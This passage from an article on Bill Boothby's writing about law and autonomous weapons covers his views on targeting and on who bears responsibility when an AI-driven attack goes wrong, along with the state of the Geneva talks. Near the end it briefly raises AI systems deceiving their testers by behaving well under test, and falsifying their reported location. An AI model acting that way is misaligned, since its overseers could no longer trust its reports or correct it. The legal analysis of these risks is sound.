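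Such a limit would probably have saved the refugees on foot, though not a family hidden under the canvas of a truck. It would have to be low because the drone could not raise it for a more valuable target, so the attacker would have to forgo some lawful attacks. The limit also would not help if the offensive were canceled, because the drone would keep using the value the planners gave each tank at takeoff.

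## Reception of the book and Boothby's later views

Reviewers and later writers have treated *The Law of Targeting* mainly as a general reference work on targeting. Its few pages on autonomous attack seem to have attracted much less comment, although Boothby has returned to the subject at length, especially to who is responsible for an attack that goes wrong.

### Reviews and citations

A bookseller's page for *The Law of Targeting* quotes three reviews. Emily Crawford, in the *British Yearbook of International Law*, found the book "detailed and precise in its analysis" and thought Boothby's military experience made it more valuable. Robin Geiss, in *Global Law Books*, welcomed an up-to-date account of all the rules on the conduct of hostilities, including the disputed ones. David Bentley of Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, liked the clear structure, the chapter summaries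 and the index.

Extracts like these are meant to sell a book, so they are unlikely to include criticism. Bentley's praise is still informative, because summaries and a good index matter most to a legal adviser who has to find a rule quickly. None of the extracts mentions autonomous attack, but this is little evidence of what the reviewers thought about it, because a topic that fills about five of 652 pages would rarely appear in a promotional quotation. The *Osgoode Hall Law Journal* in Canada also published a short notice of the book, Burd's *Book Notes*.

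Saxon's 2016 article on human dignity directly addresses the argument about autonomous attack. He cites the book for the conditions that planners would have to set, then disputes that planning is enough. Vestner cites Boothby's 2013 chapter, not this book. Van Coller (2025) reviewed Boothby's later book on AI in *‘AI Warfare and the Law’ by Bill Boothby* and listed *The Law of Targeting* with three other titles as foundational work. This supports the book's standing as a general text but does not show whether van Coller accepts section 14.6.

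### Schmitt and Thurnher against a ban

Three months after Boothby's book came out, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) answered that an outright ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". Their article, which grew partly out of Schmitt's earlier reply to Human Rights Watch, argues that campaigners underestimate how much existing law will control these weapons. They write that some conceivable systems would be unlawful under customary law with or without a new treaty, and that the law would severely limit the use of others.

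That is close to Boothby's view, but Schmitt and Thurnher also make a policy argument. They considered a ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and they warned that a ban could rule out weapons that might harm fewer civilians than existing ones. The drones in Ukraine have made the first reason out of date. Such weapons might still harm fewer civilians, but that claim now needs evidence from real attacks.

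Their forecast of future wars poses a problem for Boothby's argument. They expected armies to remove people from the decision to attack because remote control takes many staff (at least 55 for one Predator, by an estimate they cite), enemies can jam the link, and combat may become too fast for human operators. If an attacker says that human precautions are impractical, Boothby answers that other methods of attack would allow them. But if remote control becomes too slow or too easy to jam, fewer of those methods will be available, and his argument would depend more on the duties that apply regardless of what is feasible.

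A common background is enough to explain the similar conclusions, so they do not show that Boothby influenced the article. Schmitt was general editor of the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare, to which Boothby contributed, and the article relies on the air warfare manual that first led Boothby to write about autonomy. An early footnote in the article lists works on the legality of autonomous weapons by Thurnher, Anderson and Waxman, and Wagner, but none by Boothby.

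### Responsibility in Boothby's earlier work

In *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack*, a journal article published in the same year as the book, Boothby writes that people must be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. Both points limit when someone is to blame for a bad attack.

If the planners of the desert search in the earlier example had skipped a surveillance flight that would have revealed the approaching refugees, they would probably have broken Article 57, and their state would be responsible for the breach. A prosecutor would need more to convict them personally, such as proof that they meant to hit civilians or knew the harm would be clearly excessive. If they had ordered the flight and received a false report, they might have done nothing wrong.

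Both points concern people who plan or carry out attacks. With an autonomous aircraft, a software designer or tester may have made the decisive mistake years earlier, when choosing the training pictures or leaving a class of vehicle out of the tests. Article 57 does little to address such mistakes because its duties fall mainly on those who plan or decide upon an attack.

### The 2025 book

*AI Warfare and the Law* appeared on January 14, 2025 as a volume of the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies*. It has fifteen chapters and 540 pages, and is free to download. Boothby says he decided the field needed another book in late 2023, when he was asked to review a doctoral thesis by Jonathan Kwik. He wanted to go beyond the "somewhat generalised treatment" of earlier years, and he names his own paper for the air warfare group as a prime example.

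According to Boothby's abstract, the book mainly aims to work out what AI must be able to do to satisfy the law. The questions about distinction described earlier serve this aim, but the book covers much more than attacks on tanks and soldiers.

Under the law of neutrality, for example, a country at war must not fire in, to, from or through neutral territory, and if it learns that it has done so, it must end the violation. For a human crew, this is mostly a matter of reading a map correctly. In his slides on the book, Boothby infers that an AI system must be transparent and must not falsify its location. If a drone strays across a border and reports the wrong position, its own side will not know that there is a violation to end. Reliable position reporting is therefore part of complying with neutrality, although the rule itself is only about where people may fight.

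The slides also contrast "it can" with "it will" in weapons testing. A demonstration in which a drone turns back at a border shows that it can, but a commander needs to know that it will, including when the satellite signal is weak or subject to interference.

The emphasis has changed since 2012, when Boothby relied on planners to supply the judgments that a machine could not make. The newer method starts with a specification for the machine. The two approaches are compatible, because a system that lacks an ability may still be usable if people make up for it. Boothby doesn't claim to have found every ability that matters. He expects to revise the book as the technology changes and has invited readers to send corrections.

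### Who answers for a wrong attack

The book's other purpose is to address responsibility. Boothby complains that conference speakers often ignored the subject, and that when someone in the audience raised it, the usual answer was that the commander is always responsible. He thinks this answer is too simple. Legal responsibility requires a rule that places a particular obligation on an identifiable person or organization, so he goes through the law that applies to software designers, manufacturers, procurers, testers, legal reviewers and defense ministry officials, as well as commanders and operators.

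Boothby's slides offer a set of questions for deciding where responsibility lies:

1. Did the act fall within the person's duties?
2. Did the person fail to perform it to the required standard?
3. Did a bad outcome result?
4. Does the person deserve blame?
5. Do other factors share the responsibility?
6. What was the primary cause?

In an invented case, a drone mistakes a tractor for an armored carrier and kills the farmer. Its testers had used almost no pictures of farm machinery, because the ministry was buying the drone for use in empty desert. The legal reviewer approved it for desert use only. An official then left that restriction out of the instructions, and a commander sent the drone over farmland.

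The testers and the reviewer probably did their jobs, since a weapon review normally considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. The official had a duty to pass on the restriction and did not, and that failure looks like the primary cause. The commander's responsibility is harder to judge. If the instructions did not indicate a problem, the commander had some reason to trust the drone. But the commander also had to take precautions for this particular attack, and anyone who knew that farmers were working there should have asked whether the software could recognize a tractor.

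Now suppose the official had passed on the restriction and the commander ignored it. Most of the blame would move to the commander. Under a rule that the commander is always responsible, the commander would be held responsible in both cases, and the ministry would have no reason to improve its paperwork.

### The limits of criminal law

Finding the official responsible does not establish criminal guilt. Boothby notes that machines have no criminal responsibility, that international crimes require intent and knowledge, and that a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks both. He asks whether the software designer could count as the perpetrator. A designer who deliberately built a drone to hunt civilians might, but one who chose poor training data would be hard to convict.

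Boothby raises command responsibility by asking whether the commander should have known. Under this doctrine, superiors are liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It seems a natural way to fill the gap, but it normally requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and if the only "subordinate" is a drone, there may be no underlying crime. Boothby also asks who directs an attack when a general AI system selects the target and arranges everything itself. That question is harder still, because the commander may have approved only a broad aim.

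Other kinds of law can reach people whom criminal law can't. The slides list contract, negligence, product liability, employment law, military discipline and official inquiries. In the tractor case, the ministry could discipline its official, and an inquiry could establish how the restriction got lost. These remedies are much less useful to the farmer's family. They vary by country, and a contract between a ministry and a manufacturer mainly protects the ministry. The family's best claim may be against the state, since Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

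When responsibility is spread so widely, eight people may each do slightly less than they should, with none of them careless enough to deserve serious blame. The rule that "the commander is always responsible" gives one person a strong reason to be careful, though it is crude. Boothby's approach can keep that benefit only if each person's duties are clear before the attack, so that an inquiry doesn't have to invent them afterwards.

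### What a commander may assume

In his 2026 post for the Lieber Institute, Boothby moves further from the idea that the commander bears all the responsibility. He considers commanders entitled to assume that the systems issued to them are lawful, because states should not acquire weapons that break the law that applies to those states. Commanders must stay within any limits set in the weapon review or in the document describing how the state intends to use the system.

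The assumption of lawfulness is sensible for a rifle or a conventional bomb. A commander in the field can't inspect a neural network, and the law shouldn't require it. But Boothby also expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to accept, for some purposes, AI that is not completely trustworthy. A commander may then receive a system that the state knows is imperfect, and can reasonably assume it is lawful only if the state explains the imperfections in terms a commander can use. An instruction such as "Do not use within five kilometers of farmland" would be enough, but a commander couldn't use a trustworthiness score of eight out of ten to decide whether to launch.

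Boothby wants testers to work from a complete list of what can make a system go wrong. His examples include bias, hacking, corrupted software, a misunderstood task, a manufacturer's fault and deception by the AI. A different person could be responsible for each. But nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, and deception is especially hard to test for because a deceptive system might behave well during the test.

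Boothby concedes in the post that when an AI process fails, people may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all, and so may be unable to allocate responsibility promptly. This is a problem for the scheme of responsibility because the last of his six questions is what the primary cause was. Investigators can't answer it if they can't tell whether the tractor was destroyed because of bad training data or hacking. Linked AI systems make this worse, since each may work properly alone while the combination produces an error that nobody can trace.

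One option is to hold people responsible for approving a system that nobody can explain. Their approval is dated and signed, even when the cause of a later error is unknown. Boothby's suggestion that states set thresholds of trustworthiness would help, because an inquiry could at least check whether the system met the threshold and who accepted the remaining risk. He leaves accountability out of the post, so this proposal extends his argument.

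### The prospect of new law

Van Coller reports that Boothby thinks it is probably unrealistic to expect new law soon, so the 2025 book concentrates on what existing law requires. Van Coller reviews the book favorably. He finds its recommendations on clearer guidelines and accountability practical, and notes that Boothby supports neither an absolute ban nor unrestricted development. He also warns that readers new to the law of war may struggle with the doctrinal parts, and that the book is written mainly from a NATO perspective. This matters because the book is meant to guide practice, and some states developing autonomous weapons are outside NATO and may read the same rules differently. The review is only three pages long and mostly describes the book, so it doesn't test the scheme of responsibility against hard cases.

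States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), the lawyer Antonio Coco describes the eleven guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 and a draft from May 2025. The draft would ban weapons whose effects their operators cannot anticipate or control as the law requires, and regulate the rest. It also keeps responsibility with people throughout a weapon's life, much as Boothby does. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But in November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status (Løvold, *Russia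 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The Associated Press gives 2028 as the target date, though any single country can still block an agreement then. Almost two years after Boothby's book appeared, the talks had produced no binding rules, which bears out his doubt so far.
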